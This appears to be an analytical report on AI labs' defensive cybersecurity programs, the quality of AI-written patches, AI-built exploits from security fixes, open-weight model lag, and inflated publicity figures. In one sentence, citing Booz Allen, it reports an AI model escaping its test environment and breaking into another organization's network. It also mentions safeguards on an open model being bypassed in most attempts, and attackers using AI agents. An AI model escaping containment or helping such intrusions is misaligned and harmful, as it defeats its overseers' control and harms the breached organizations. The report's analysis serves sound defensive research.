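Maintainers can also turn down a patch that works. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers judged 296 AI-written changes for ordinary programming tasks. After an adjustment for their strictness, they would have rejected about half of the changes that passed automatic tests. The adjustment was large because they approved only 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had accepted.

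The models are improving quickly. On the same 63 flaws, the best result rose from 33 correct patches in 2025 to about 45 in early 2026, and choosing among patches from three different agents usually did even better. But between 20% and 40% of the patches that passed every automatic check in Team Atlanta's test were wrong, and CodeMender relies on similar checks. Google describes its engineers' review of CodeMender's patches as temporary. If it ends that review too early, maintainers will have to catch the bad patches themselves. Patch the Planet avoids this problem by paying experts to check patches. This saves maintainers more time but costs far more than the $2 or $3 that 1Password spent on each attempt.

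### What each company reports

| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 2,055 issues in 72 open-source projects | Big Sleep: early public notices of flaws reported to vendors |
| Fixes | 472 patches accepted by open-source projects | CodeMender: 72 by October 2025; Chrome: 1,072 in two versions |
| Patches rejected or later found faulty | Not published | Chrome: not published; CodeMender: no figure in the July 2026 announcement |
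| Who checks the work | Trail of Bits engineers | Google's own engineers |
| What outsiders can check | First-week list of code changes and reports; CVEs | Public notices, CVEs and open-source code |
| Evidence of a foiled attack | Five Firefox entries withdrawn from a contest | SQLite flaw, with only Google's word about the attackers |

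## Do defenders gain more than attackers from the same models?

A model that finds flaws for a defender can also help an attacker exploit them. Defenders probably gain more in software that updates itself within days, such as browsers. Attackers may gain more where fixes take months to install, because AI models can now turn a published patch into a working exploit within hours.

### From patch to attack

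Exploiting a software flaw has become the most common way into an organization. It started 31% of the data breaches in Verizon's 2026 report, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026*. The rest started in other ways, such as with stolen passwords, so even perfect patching would not have stopped them.

Organizations took a median of 43 days to install a patch, up from 32 days a year earlier. They had 50% more critical flaws to patch and patched only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of those known to be exploited, CPO Magazine reported. The 43-day median presumably leaves out flaws that organizations never patched, so the real delay is longer. Verizon's data end in October 2025, so the 2026 models did not cause this slowdown.

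VulnCheck's median time from a flaw's publication to its known exploitation is 80 days, longer than the 43-day median for patching. But the danger comes from the quickest attackers and the slowest patchers, and medians don't show how quick or slow they are. According to Digital Today, attackers used a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after its disclosure, and one in a program called Marimo after less than ten hours.

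It is unclear whether such quick attacks have become more common. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 the year before. VulnCheck, which includes flaws of every severity, found no such jump. It counted roughly 200 flaws exploited within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, in line with 2024 and 2025.

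A patch helps attackers because they can compare the new version with the old one to find the flaw. Turning the flaw into a reliable attack used to take weeks, and few people had the expertise to do it. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 analysis in which 16 of 25 flaws took attackers a month or more to exploit. The WannaCry worm struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft published the patch that would have stopped it.

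Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic measured how much of this work AI can do. They gave Mythos Preview 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs programs on web pages. The model triggered 14 of the flaws and built working exploits for eight, all within about 12 hours. Mozilla publishes fixes in its source code before it ships them, and for these patches the median wait was 19 days. The model finished its first exploit in under an hour, 18 days before Firefox users could get the fix.

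Windows was a harder test because Microsoft doesn't publish its source code. Mythos Preview still built exploits for eight of 21 flaws, for an average of about $2,000 each. Microsoft's update service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's computers, and doesn't force a restart until day 11.

These exploits were not complete attacks, because the researchers tested Firefox's engine outside the browser and the Windows exploits work only for someone who already has limited access to the machine. Anthropic's best public model at the time, with its safeguards switched off, built two of the Firefox exploits and none for Windows, so attackers without Mythos could do much less in June.

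That changed within five months, when Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, used GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, to exploit Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. They succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. In one demonstration, just visiting a web page let an attacker copy files from the visitor's computer.

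By June, Mozilla had moved its small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. If fixes are spread evenly through the month, a monthly update leaves each fix public for about two weeks on average before users can install it. A weekly update cuts that to three or four days. This protects users sooner from every flaw Mozilla fixes, even if nobody finds any more flaws.

### More flaws, few more known attacks

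Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. AI appears to be helping people find more flaws, according to VulnCheck, but exploitation has grown more slowly. In the first half of the year, the number of new CVEs rose 45% from the previous six months, while the number of newly exploited flaws rose only 10%.

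VulnCheck divides the second number by the first to get an exploitation rate of 1.4%, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. The rate doesn't measure the chance that attackers will eventually use a new flaw, because many of the flaws they started exploiting in 2026 were published earlier, and they may not exploit some of the new ones for years.

VulnCheck's figures imply about 11,000 more CVEs than in the previous half-year and about 45 more exploited flaws, or four for every 1,000 additional CVEs. Even those four may be unrelated to the surge in CVEs. As with the flaws that Anthropic reported, this suggests that publication has done little harm so far, but also that most of the fixes prevented few attacks.

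Attackers seem to exploit flaws found with AI about as often as other flaws. Of the 1,061 that VulnCheck could identify as found with AI, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. If AI were mainly finding the flaws that attackers want, one might expect a higher rate, unless users installed the fixes unusually fast.

Finding more flaws can even leave an organization worse off. In an invented example, a company has time to fix 500 flaws a year and picks them at random. If it faces 1,000 flaws, of which attackers will use 14, it fixes seven of the 14 on average and remains exposed to the other seven. If it faces 2,000 flaws, of which attackers will use 16, it fixes four on average and remains exposed to 12. A sensible company wouldn't pick at random. CISA now tells US government agencies to patch some flaws within three days, based on signs such as known attacks and exposure to the internet. Knowing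 which flaws attackers are likely to use becomes more valuable as the number of flaws grows.

The number of flaws matters less when one update fixes many of them. In October 2026 Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*. Installing a Windows update takes about as long whether it fixes ten flaws or a hundred, although a larger update may be more likely to break something. The same 1,400 fixes spread over hundreds of open-source projects would take far more work to install. But a release that large also gives attackers many more changes to study on the day it comes out.

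### The case for a head start

If attackers will soon have a powerful model, giving it to defenders first lets them fix flaws that attackers can't yet find. This was Anthropic's reason for restricting Mythos Preview. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, makes a similar point and calls the defenders' head start a "preparation time". This head start ends when a comparable open-weight model appears, which anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of such a model can't monitor its users or withdraw it, and people can remove its safeguards.

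Lee and Barry estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed models in cybersecurity for the research group Epoch AI in October (*Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, 2026). GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on their index of cybersecurity skills, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

Other estimates are shorter. AISI tested an earlier version, GLM-5.2, and found it four months behind on narrow tasks and almost seven months behind on long simulated attacks. In 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months. Anthropic counted about five months between its announcement of Mythos Preview and the arrival of GLM-5.3 (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reported that, on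 one test of finding known flaws, GLM-5.3 beat the best American models its developer compared it with. The head start may therefore be shorter for finding flaws than for carrying out a whole attack.

Restricting a model also keeps it from most defenders. Saxe objected in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that defenders were being denied the most advanced model just as attackers got an open one that was nearly as good and whose use nobody could monitor. Anthropic widened access later in the year, which partly answers the objection. How well the rest of the objection holds up depends on whether the chosen partners used the months before then to protect everyone else, which depends on how quickly fixes reach users.

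### Illustration: what fits into 200 days?

Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months is about 200 days. If defenders get a new model on day 0 and attackers get an equally good one on day 200, defenders can fix a flaw reported on day 150 in time only if they write and install the patch within 50 days.

The table applies this to four kinds of software. The browser's 30 days is Chrome's average in Project Zero's earlier data, and the seven days for installation is an assumption. For Windows, the 90 days is Microsoft's average in Project Zero's 2025 reports, and Microsoft's update service forces a restart at 11 days. The library gets a patch at the common 90-day deadline, and companies install it after 43 days, the median Verizon reported. The hospital is the hypothetical one whose scan viewer contained the faulty image library.

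| | Report to patch | Patch to installation | Total | Last day to report the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser with automatic updates | 30 days | 7 days | 37 days | Day 163 |
| Windows computer at a company | 90 days | 11 days | 101 days | Day 99 |
| Shared library at a typical company | 90 days | 43 days | 133 days | Day 67 |
| Hospital's scan viewer | 42 days | about 210 days | about 250 days | None |

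If researchers report flaws at a steady pace over the 200 days, about 82% of the browser fixes, 50% of the Windows fixes and 34% of the library fixes arrive in time. The hospital gets none in time. With a head start of only 120 days, close to AISI's lower estimate, the shares fall to 69% for the browser, 16% for Windows and zero for the library.

Even these figures overstate the defenders' head start. At the median, half of the patch installations haven't happened yet. The figures are also measured from when a lab reports a flaw, so they leave out the time a confirmed flaw waits in the lab's own queue, which shortens the head start. And once a patch is public, attackers don't need an equally good model, because exploiting a flaw from its patch is easier than finding it.

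Glasswing fits this pattern, since Mozilla patched Firefox far faster than most other open-source projects patched their software. A lab that wants to give defenders a longer head start could delay its own releases, but not other companies' models. Paying for quicker patching and installation would have much the same effect as a longer head start, and would still help after the head start ended.

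### Attacks that used AI

In fall 2025, Anthropic reported the first large espionage campaign in which AI did nearly all of the work, according to *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) by the consultancy Booz Allen. Booz Allen also describes a July 2026 incident in which an AI model escaped its test environment and broke into another organization's network. A count of attacks by criminals and spies would omit this incident, but the harm still came from building more capable models.

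Reports have become more frequent since then. In August, researchers at the company Dream found that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. In October, attackers used PHP2Shell, an exploit for servers that run PHP. A group with suspected links to China used AI to help take full control of 25 servers, then targeted the system that manages user accounts in a US government environment (The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026)). Attackers also got password data from a European government body, and there were signs that AI agents had taken part (The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026)).

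Criminals are also using agents. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes gangs that let AI carry out steps of a break-in after a person had approved those steps. The gangs targeted an estimated 62 organizations, though not all of them necessarily lost data.

These cases show that attackers use AI, but not how many of the attacks would have failed without it. The gangs attacked devices at the edge of company networks, which were already a favorite target before AI agents could do this work. AI may have let the same people attack more victims, or it may have let less skilled people carry out attacks they couldn't have managed before, which would be a bigger change.

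AI labs can report only the misuse they can see. Fasano and colleagues got around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, but others have reached similar conclusions about open models. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Attackers who run such a model on their own machines leave no record with any lab. If attackers switch to open models, reported misuse could fall while attacks increase.

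### Compared with what?

An AI lab's defensive program may look good compared with having the model but no program, and much worse compared with never having built the model. Suppose attacks through software flaws do $100 million of harm a year. A new model would raise that to $130 million, but the lab's defensive program brings it down to $115 million. The program averts $15 million of harm a year, but people are still $15 million a year worse off than before the model.

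The lab's net effect depends on what competitors would have done if it had not built the model. Suppose a competitor would have released an equally capable model six months later, with no defensive program. Harm in the first year would then have been $50 million in the first half and $65 million in the second, the same $115 million total as with the lab. In that case the lab did no net harm over the year, and its program makes people better off afterward. If the competitor would have run an equally good program, the total without the lab would have been $107.5 million, so the lab did $7.5 million of harm by going first. All of these figures are invented.

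The right comparison depends on the decision. A lab that already has a model and is deciding whether to pay for defense should compare the expected outcomes with and without the program. Someone judging whether the lab's work as a whole makes people safer has to count the attacks its models make possible and how much sooner the lab's work made those models available. The lab can count the fixes as a benefit and dismiss the attacks as inevitable only if it shows that competitors would have enabled them anyway.

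Some people doubt that such a model does much harm. Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had been free to download in April. Lambert expected more attacks but no sudden break with the past, since little had visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3 became available. A few weeks later, after October's wave of serious flaws and attacks, Lambert largely stood by this view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), but was nervous about it and doubted that "fine" was the right word.

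The comparison with GLM-5.3 is imperfect because defenders had already been using Mythos for months when people could first download that model. A calm September therefore doesn't prove that April would have been calm too. But most of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported were still unpatched in September, so the head start can't explain all of the calm. If Lambert is right, restricting Mythos achieved less than Anthropic hoped, but Anthropic also did less harm by building it. It would be inconsistent to call the model too weak to threaten anyone while blaming Anthropic for arming attackers, or to credit the head start with averting a disaster while dismissing the danger of building the model.

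### Two forecasts

CNAS gave three reasons in 2025 why AI might come to favor attackers. The best models might become so expensive to run that defenders can't afford to check all their systems, while attackers can afford to check a few promising targets. AI might carry out whole attacks without human help, faster than people can. AI systems also make mistakes, which matter less to an attacker who doesn't mind collateral damage than to a defender who has to keep a hospital running.

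The argument that costs favor attackers is strongest for a company defending its own network. If a thorough search costs $10,000 per system and the company has 1,000 systems, it must spend $10 million, while an attacker can search ten of them for $100,000. The argument is much weaker for shared software, because a single search of an image library, for example, can protect everyone who uses it at a tiny cost to each. Prices have also fallen for all but the newest capabilities. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2, which came out four months later.

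Whole attacks without human help were once only forecast, but have now been demonstrated. Booz Allen reports that one leading model completed every stage of an attack on a real network by itself. AISI, which runs similar tests, warns that its simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Real attackers would face both at a well-defended company, but perhaps neither at a small one.

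The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) predicts that attackers will benefit first but that defenders could benefit more in the long run. AI can reduce the time and steps attackers need for work such as looking for targets and flaws. Defenders have to coordinate people, test changes and avoid interrupting services, which are harder to speed up. The National Academies think continuous AI-run defense and better-designed software could eventually shift the balance toward defenders, but only with sustained investment. They expect restrictions on access to models to give defenders more time, but not to last.

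VulnCheck was more optimistic about the near term. In its report on the first half of 2026, it judged that giving defenders the best models was more likely to help them strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. It called the effect of AI so far real but modest. The October attacks came later, and they are too few and too poorly documented to refute that judgment. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), leaders of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance had warned in June that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. By the fall, flaws were being published much faster, but nobody had shown a comparable rise in damage.

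The two forecasts are compatible with the evidence on patching. Attackers and defenders can both find flaws and write exploits faster, but patch installation had slowed even before the new models arrived. Unless installation speeds up too, attackers will benefit more from each published flaw than they used to. Defenders could gain the advantage later if more software updated itself and if developers used the models to catch flaws before release, when there is no patch for an attacker to study.

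### Who gets the defense

CFR's *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point* names Amazon, Apple, Google, Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft and Nvidia as Glasswing partners. All are large American companies. Choosing them made some sense, because people worldwide use their products and benefit when they fix a flaw. But a ministry that runs its own tax software, or a clinic that buys its records system from a small local company, doesn't benefit unless somebody searches that software too. Countries whose companies and agencies had no early access had to rely on others to choose which software to search.

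Small organizations can often get a patch for free but have nobody to test and install it. Healey and Jain had already found that small businesses became more likely to suffer an incident, while the largest firms became less likely to. Faster exploitation could widen that gap. If attackers need hours instead of weeks, a company that patches in three days loses little, but one that takes two months loses nearly all the protection that slow attackers used to give it.

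Owners of old and specialized equipment are worse off still. Xiao and colleagues point to industrial controls, medical devices and internet-connected appliances, which may have fixed maintenance schedules or software that only the manufacturer can change. Even with the best AI model, the owner can't install a fix that the manufacturer hasn't released. Disconnecting the device from the internet or replacing it may help more.

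Open-weight models end the head start, but they also give excluded defenders access. A government or hospital can run one on its own computers without sending sensitive code to a foreign company, and no lab can withdraw it. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too. Such models mainly benefit organizations whose staff can verify and fix the flaws a model finds, while attackers can use the same model against organizations without such staff.

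## How does publicity distort these programs?

A company that runs a defensive program gains from looking effective, and it decides what to count and when to announce the results. Most of the distortion comes from readers taking accurate numbers to mean more than they do.

### How 10,000 findings became "10,000+ CVEs"

When Anthropic launched Glasswing in April 2026, it said Mythos Preview had already found "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities", as Garrity recalls in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*. Six weeks later, reviewers had confirmed 1,094 flaws of high or critical severity in open-source software. Unless the rest were in other companies' products, the "thousands" must have included many candidates that nobody had checked.

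On May 22, Anthropic said that it and its partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Later in the same announcement, it credited the partners alone with that total and gave separate figures for its own scan of open-source projects. It did not say whether anyone had confirmed the partners' findings. It was more careful about its own scan, saying that Mythos Preview "estimates" 6,202 of the flaws to be high or critical.

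Reports published within days were less careful. Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws* described the 6,202 as high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities without mentioning that the ratings were the model's own. *Anthropic Reveals Claude Mythos AI Helped Discover More Than 10,000 Vulnerabilities* (2026), from Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, did the same. The Next Web's headline, *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month*, called all of the flaws critical, though the article's text called them high- or critical-severity candidates.

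The worst case was Daily Security Review's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month*. According to the dashboard text that Coopersmith quoted, Anthropic's open-source findings had by then led to 88 CVEs or equivalent advisories.

The Next Web and Daily Security Review also confused the partners' search with Anthropic's own. The Next Web wrote that 1,726 of the 10,000 flaws were confirmed and only 97 patched, but those two numbers come from Anthropic's open-source scan. Mozilla alone had fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, so 97 could not have been the total for everyone. The mistake made Glasswing's record on repairs look worse than it was. It was an easy mistake to make because Anthropic had combined both searches in one total near the top of its update. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced about 150 new partners on June 2, repeated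 the 10,000 figure but clearly attributed the flaws to the existing partners.

### Grading one's own findings

Anyone who both finds a flaw and rates its severity has a reason to rate it high. In May, reviewers upheld only 62.4% of the high and critical ratings from Claude that they checked. Anthropic applied that rate to all 6,202 flaws Claude had rated high or critical and projected that nearly 3,900 were serious. This assumes that the 4,450 unreviewed flaws were as serious as the reviewed ones. They were probably less serious, because the outside firms get the most serious-looking candidates first. If reviewers upheld 40% of the unreviewed ratings, the total would be about 2,900.

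Garrity objected that the ledger gives severity ratings without the reasons for them. The usual scoring system, CVSS, combines separate judgments, such as whether an attacker must log in first, into a score from 0 to 10. If the ledger included those judgments, outsiders could see where Claude goes wrong. Anthropic did publish the gap between Claude's ratings and the reviewers', and it says it will generally accept the maintainer's rating when the two disagree.

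Companies that pay bounties have the opposite temptation, to underrate flaws, because a lower rating means a smaller reward. Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang note in *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* that even honest rating mistakes discourage people from looking for severe flaws. If a company wrongly downgrades 30% of severe flaws, the average payment for finding one falls from $10,000 to $7,000 plus 30% of the smaller reward.

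### Credits and product launches

A donor that gives credits sets the price used to value its gift. Suppose a scan costs a lab $3,000 to run and has a list price of $10,000. The lab can spend $3 million giving away 1,000 scans and announce a $10 million donation. The best-known example is Anthropic's pledge of $100 million in credits for Glasswing, alongside $4 million in cash. Unlike cash, credits also get security teams used to the donor's product.

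Anthropic also used the May update to advertise Claude Security, which business customers had been able to try for three weeks, and to offer qualifying customers the tools its partners had used. A commenter on Schneier's blog found the timing suspiciously close to Anthropic's stock market listing. The timing proves little, because Anthropic releases products so often that a listing on almost any date would fall near a launch.

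The timing affected which numbers looked good. Anthropic reported about six weeks into the program, but maintainers normally get 90 days to fix a flaw. It could already announce impressive discoveries, but, as it pointed out, maintainers had not had time to finish most of the fixes. If it had waited until September, it could have reported 421 patches instead of 97.

### Famous software gets searched twice

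A flaw in Firefox makes a better headline than one in a little-known library. It may also matter more, because so many people use the browser. It is therefore sensible to choose popular targets, unless everyone chooses the same ones. AISLE, ZeroPath, OpenAI and Anthropic have all searched curl. Garrity mentions an OpenSSL flaw that Anthropic reported well after AISLE had found it and supplied a fix. Anthropic's effort might have done more good in a project that nobody else was examining.

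*Bug Bounties and FOSS*, published by Sovereign Tech, a German public funder of open-source software, treats neglect and popularity as separate problems for maintainers. That fits what happened at curl, whose maintainers had to turn reports away, and at XZ Utils, whose overstretched maintainer accepted help from Jia Tan, the contributor who later planted a backdoor in the software.

It is hard to show that a lab chose a target for the publicity. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which must include many obscure ones. But the examples in a company's announcements are a poor guide to where it has done the most good.

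### Uber's $100,000 bounty

In 2014 a hacker found a key to Uber's online storage in public code on GitHub and downloaded data on tens of thousands of drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, began investigating. The next year Uber hired Joseph Sullivan, a former computer crime prosecutor, as its security chief. He testified to the FTC about how Uber protected its data. This account mostly follows *USA v. Sullivan* (2025), the Ninth Circuit's ruling on his appeal.

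Uber was breached again in October 2016. Hackers got into its private GitHub account, found the same type of key and downloaded the names and license numbers of about 600,000 drivers. They also took personal details of 57 million customers, according to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*.

Sullivan and his staff tracked down the hackers and pressed them to sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA). The NDA described the theft as research under Uber's bug bounty program and did not mention that they had downloaded data. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through the program, and they agreed to delete the data. The payment was in Bitcoin, according to Baker Botts' *Ninth Circuit Upholds Conviction of Former Uber Security Chief Joseph Sullivan*.

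Nobody at Uber told the FTC about the breach. Sullivan approved new statements to the agency that the company's stored data was encrypted, although the hackers had just found unencrypted data. When Dara Khosrowshahi became chief executive in 2017, Sullivan falsely told him that the hackers had downloaded nothing. Khosrowshahi discovered the truth, fired Sullivan and made the breach public.

A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, which means concealing a known felony. A judge sentenced him to three years' probation in 2023. According to Baker Botts, no executive had previously been held criminally liable for mishandling a data breach, and the case worried many people in the industry.

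On appeal, Sullivan argued that the NDA had authorized the hackers' access after the fact, so there was no felony to conceal. At the hearing, one judge asked when a payment stops being a bug bounty and becomes "unauthorized hush money", Courthouse News reported. The Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions in March 2025 and declined to rehear the case that November. The Supreme Court denied review on June 29, 2026 (*Order List*, 2026).

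The appeal judges ruled that a hacker must have permission at the time of entering a system, so a later agreement cannot supply it. They added that allowing retroactive permission would endanger honest researchers, because a company could also withdraw permission retroactively and make a previously authorized test a crime. Thieves could also steal data, demand a ransom and insist that the company rewrite its bounty rules to cover them.

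The timing of the rules and the purpose of the payment distinguish a bounty from concealment fairly clearly. Uber wrote the terms after the theft and paid to keep it quiet, whereas a company running a real bounty sets the rules before anyone starts searching and pays to learn about a flaw. Sullivan would probably have had no case to answer if Uber had paid the same $100,000 but told the FTC the truth, because neither the size of the payment nor the use of an NDA made the conduct criminal.

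### Secrecy that breaks no law

Most bounty secrecy is legal, and there is a good reason for it, since publishing a flaw before it is fixed helps attackers. But the secrecy often has no end date. Private programs on HackerOne are under "strict non-disclosure by default", and HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards* advises researchers who intend to publish anything to stay out of them. On Bugcrowd, researchers can ask for permission to publish. But the company can refuse and has no deadline for answering, according to binreaper's *The Disclosure Gap* (2026).

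Jonathan Leitschuh found a serious flaw in Zoom, the video-calling program, that affected millions of Mac users. Zoom offered him a bounty through Bugcrowd if he signed an NDA. He refused, gave the company 90 days to release a patch, and published the flaw when it didn't. Zoom fixed it after a wave of bad press, according to an investigation quoted on dotat.at. The blogger mjg59 suggests that a company wanting more than 90 days of silence should ask whether its bounty comes close to paying for it.

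Telang and Hydari (2025), in *Balancing Secrecy and Transparency in Bug Bounty Programs*, accept that bounties do good but argue that vendors have too much control over disclosure. A vendor can delay a patch while its customers are unaware of the danger, and buyers can't tell whose software is secure. In an interview with Daly (2024), who runs the website Active Cyber, Telang said that when vendors "buy silence", other programmers lose the chance to learn what caused the flaw. Telang and Hydari want mandatory disclosure standards and stronger government oversight.

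In their paper with Esther Gal-Or, they propose more specific rules, including a time limit on secrecy, with a few details published before the patch and the rest afterward. They would standardize severity ratings and reports so that people can compare them. They also suggest incentives or requirements for companies to repair flaws within a set time.

A model by Gal-Or and colleagues suggests that many companies would keep paying bounties if they lost control over publication, though companies might say otherwise. In the model, a bounty raises profits partly by removing the risk that researchers publish on their own. It remains profitable without that risk because it helps the company learn of severe flaws before attackers do. The model leaves out the fixed costs of running a program, so some companies might still end theirs. A deadline would also expose the customers of any company that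 missed it, as Project Zero's critics have long complained.

### Was Glasswing a publicity success first?

In June 2026, Schneier called Glasswing a "fantastic PR move" and complained that many news outlets had "uncritically parroted" Anthropic's claims. As a result, he wrote, it had become common wisdom that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, "which is just not true".

He was right about the press, but his claim about the model went too far. One reader replied that nobody could make that claim without the data Anthropic was withholding. Epoch AI's review later that month could not settle how much better Mythos was at finding flaws. That uncertainty is a reason to doubt the common wisdom, but it doesn't show that the common wisdom was false.

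Anthropic said in May that it gave so few details because describing its partners' findings in full would put users at risk until they had installed the patches. It promised to publish much more after that. This delay means the public record always lags behind what a new model can do.

This is a good reason to keep quiet about how a particular flaw works, but not to withhold totals. Anthropic could have said how many of the 10,000 flaws its partners had confirmed and how many they had fixed without telling attackers anything useful. The reason also gets weaker with time. In June, Garrity counted ten ledger entries that had passed the 90-day deadline with no details published, and another 168 were due to reach it within a month. Anthropic's policy allows exceptions, so the ten delays did not necessarily violate it.

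Critics gain from attention too. Garrity's post ends by inviting readers to try VulnCheck's products, which help customers decide which flaws are worth their time. Those products become easier to sell as the AI labs report more unimportant flaws. But Garrity used public records, so anyone can check the numbers.

For open-source software, the publicity came before the fixes. News of the 10,000 flaws had reached Thailand's government by May 25, when Anthropic knew of only 97 open-source patches. In the partners' own products, some fixes may have come first, since Mozilla had already repaired the 271 flaws in Firefox.

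### What publicity is good for

A patch works equally well whatever the motive of the company that paid for it. Firefox users got the same fixes whether Anthropic wanted to protect them or sell them something.

Publicity also gets flaws fixed. It worked on Zoom, and Project Zero relies on the threat of it. Gal-Or and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Arora and others, who found that vendors release patches faster once a flaw is public. They also cite Tang and Whinston, who found that publicly ranking organizations with negligent security reduced the negligence, even at some organizations that were not in the ranking.

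Publicity also brings in money, as it did for OpenSSL after Heartbleed. Anthropic says that Glasswing has spurred many other organizations to search their own code with commercially available models. It gives no figures, but this could be one of the program's larger benefits, because those organizations can fix the flaws they find. Within a company, a list of 400 serious flaws also gives the security chief something concrete to show the board when defending a budget whose best result is that nothing happens.

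A company's motive helps predict what its program will neglect. A company that wants publicity has good reason to pay for discoveries but much less reason to help a hospital install an update.

### Telling reporting from promotion

A company's publicity is easier to trust if the company also publishes results that make it look bad. Anthropic publishes how many reports it has withdrawn and how often reviewers disagree with Claude. The counter for OpenAI's Patch the Planet has no category for patches that maintainers rejected, and Google has not said how many of Chrome's AI-written fixes broke something. Anthropic has probably attracted more criticism than either, partly because critics could use the numbers it published. Unfortunately, this gives other companies a reason to withhold theirs.

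Another sign is whether definitions stay the same. When DARPA lowered its count of the flaws planted in its contest, the teams' success rate rose from 77% to 86%, although they had found no more flaws. DARPA may have had good grounds for the correction, but anyone comparing the two percentages would think the teams had improved. Definitions also need to match what readers will assume, and Anthropic's use of "disclosed" does not, because it includes flaws that only the maintainers have heard about.

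Who chose the examples also matters. Trail of Bits picked which maintainers' comments to publish about Patch the Planet, and Anthropic picked which partners' successes to describe. Stenberg, by contrast, gave curl's verdict on all 45 of its OSS Scanner reports, good and bad.

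## How could an AI lab's defensive spending be measured?

AI labs publish how many flaws they find because discoveries are easy to count. To show that their spending reduces harm, they would need to measure each step between paying for a search and preventing an attack. The National Academies report that there is no widely accepted framework even for evaluating how well AI systems attack or defend, so each lab chooses its own measures.

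### Five measures, from spending to attacks

| Measure | Formula | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per accepted fix | Everything spent on the program ÷ fixes that maintainers accepted and kept | The lab's accounts; the projects' code histories |
| Maintainer hours per report | Hours spent reading, testing and answering reports ÷ reports received | Time logs from a paid sample of maintainers |
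| Median days to patch | The time by which half of all reported flaws have a released fix | The lab's records; the projects' release dates |
| Share of users updated | Users running a fixed version after 30 days ÷ all users of the affected software | Update servers, download counts, internet scans |
| Later exploitation | Searched projects in which attackers exploited a flaw that was there during the search ÷ all searched projects | CISA's and VulnCheck's lists; incident investigators |

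The AI model is often the cheapest part of an accepted fix. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) ran 24 combinations of model and supporting software on about 150 files of one open-source project. The model cost between $0.01 and $2.90 per confirmed vulnerability. If a person earning $75 an hour takes two hours to check a report, the check costs $150.

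A lab can make its cost per fix look high or low by choosing what to include. Dividing the $4 million in cash that Anthropic pledged in April by the 629 open-source fixes gives about $6,400 per fix. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security, which TNW (2026), a technology news site, described as credits. Including the fund raises the figure to $62,000. Neither figure is the true cost, because the donations did not pay for those fixes and projects may not have used the credits. A fair figure would count only the credits that projects used, valued at the lab's cost, and would include the maintainers' time. It should also separate fixes for serious flaws from the rest, because otherwise a lab could lower its average by sending hundreds of trivial fixes.

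A search with lower model fees can cost more overall once maintainers' hours are counted. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's test, MiniMax-M3 cost $0.28 per confirmed vulnerability and the August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.50. But for every 100 confirmed vulnerabilities, MiniMax-M3 produced about 53 reports that reviewers rejected or could not confirm, while DeepSeek produced about six. If each of those reports took a maintainer two hours, choosing MiniMax-M3 would save $22 in model fees but waste 94 more hours.

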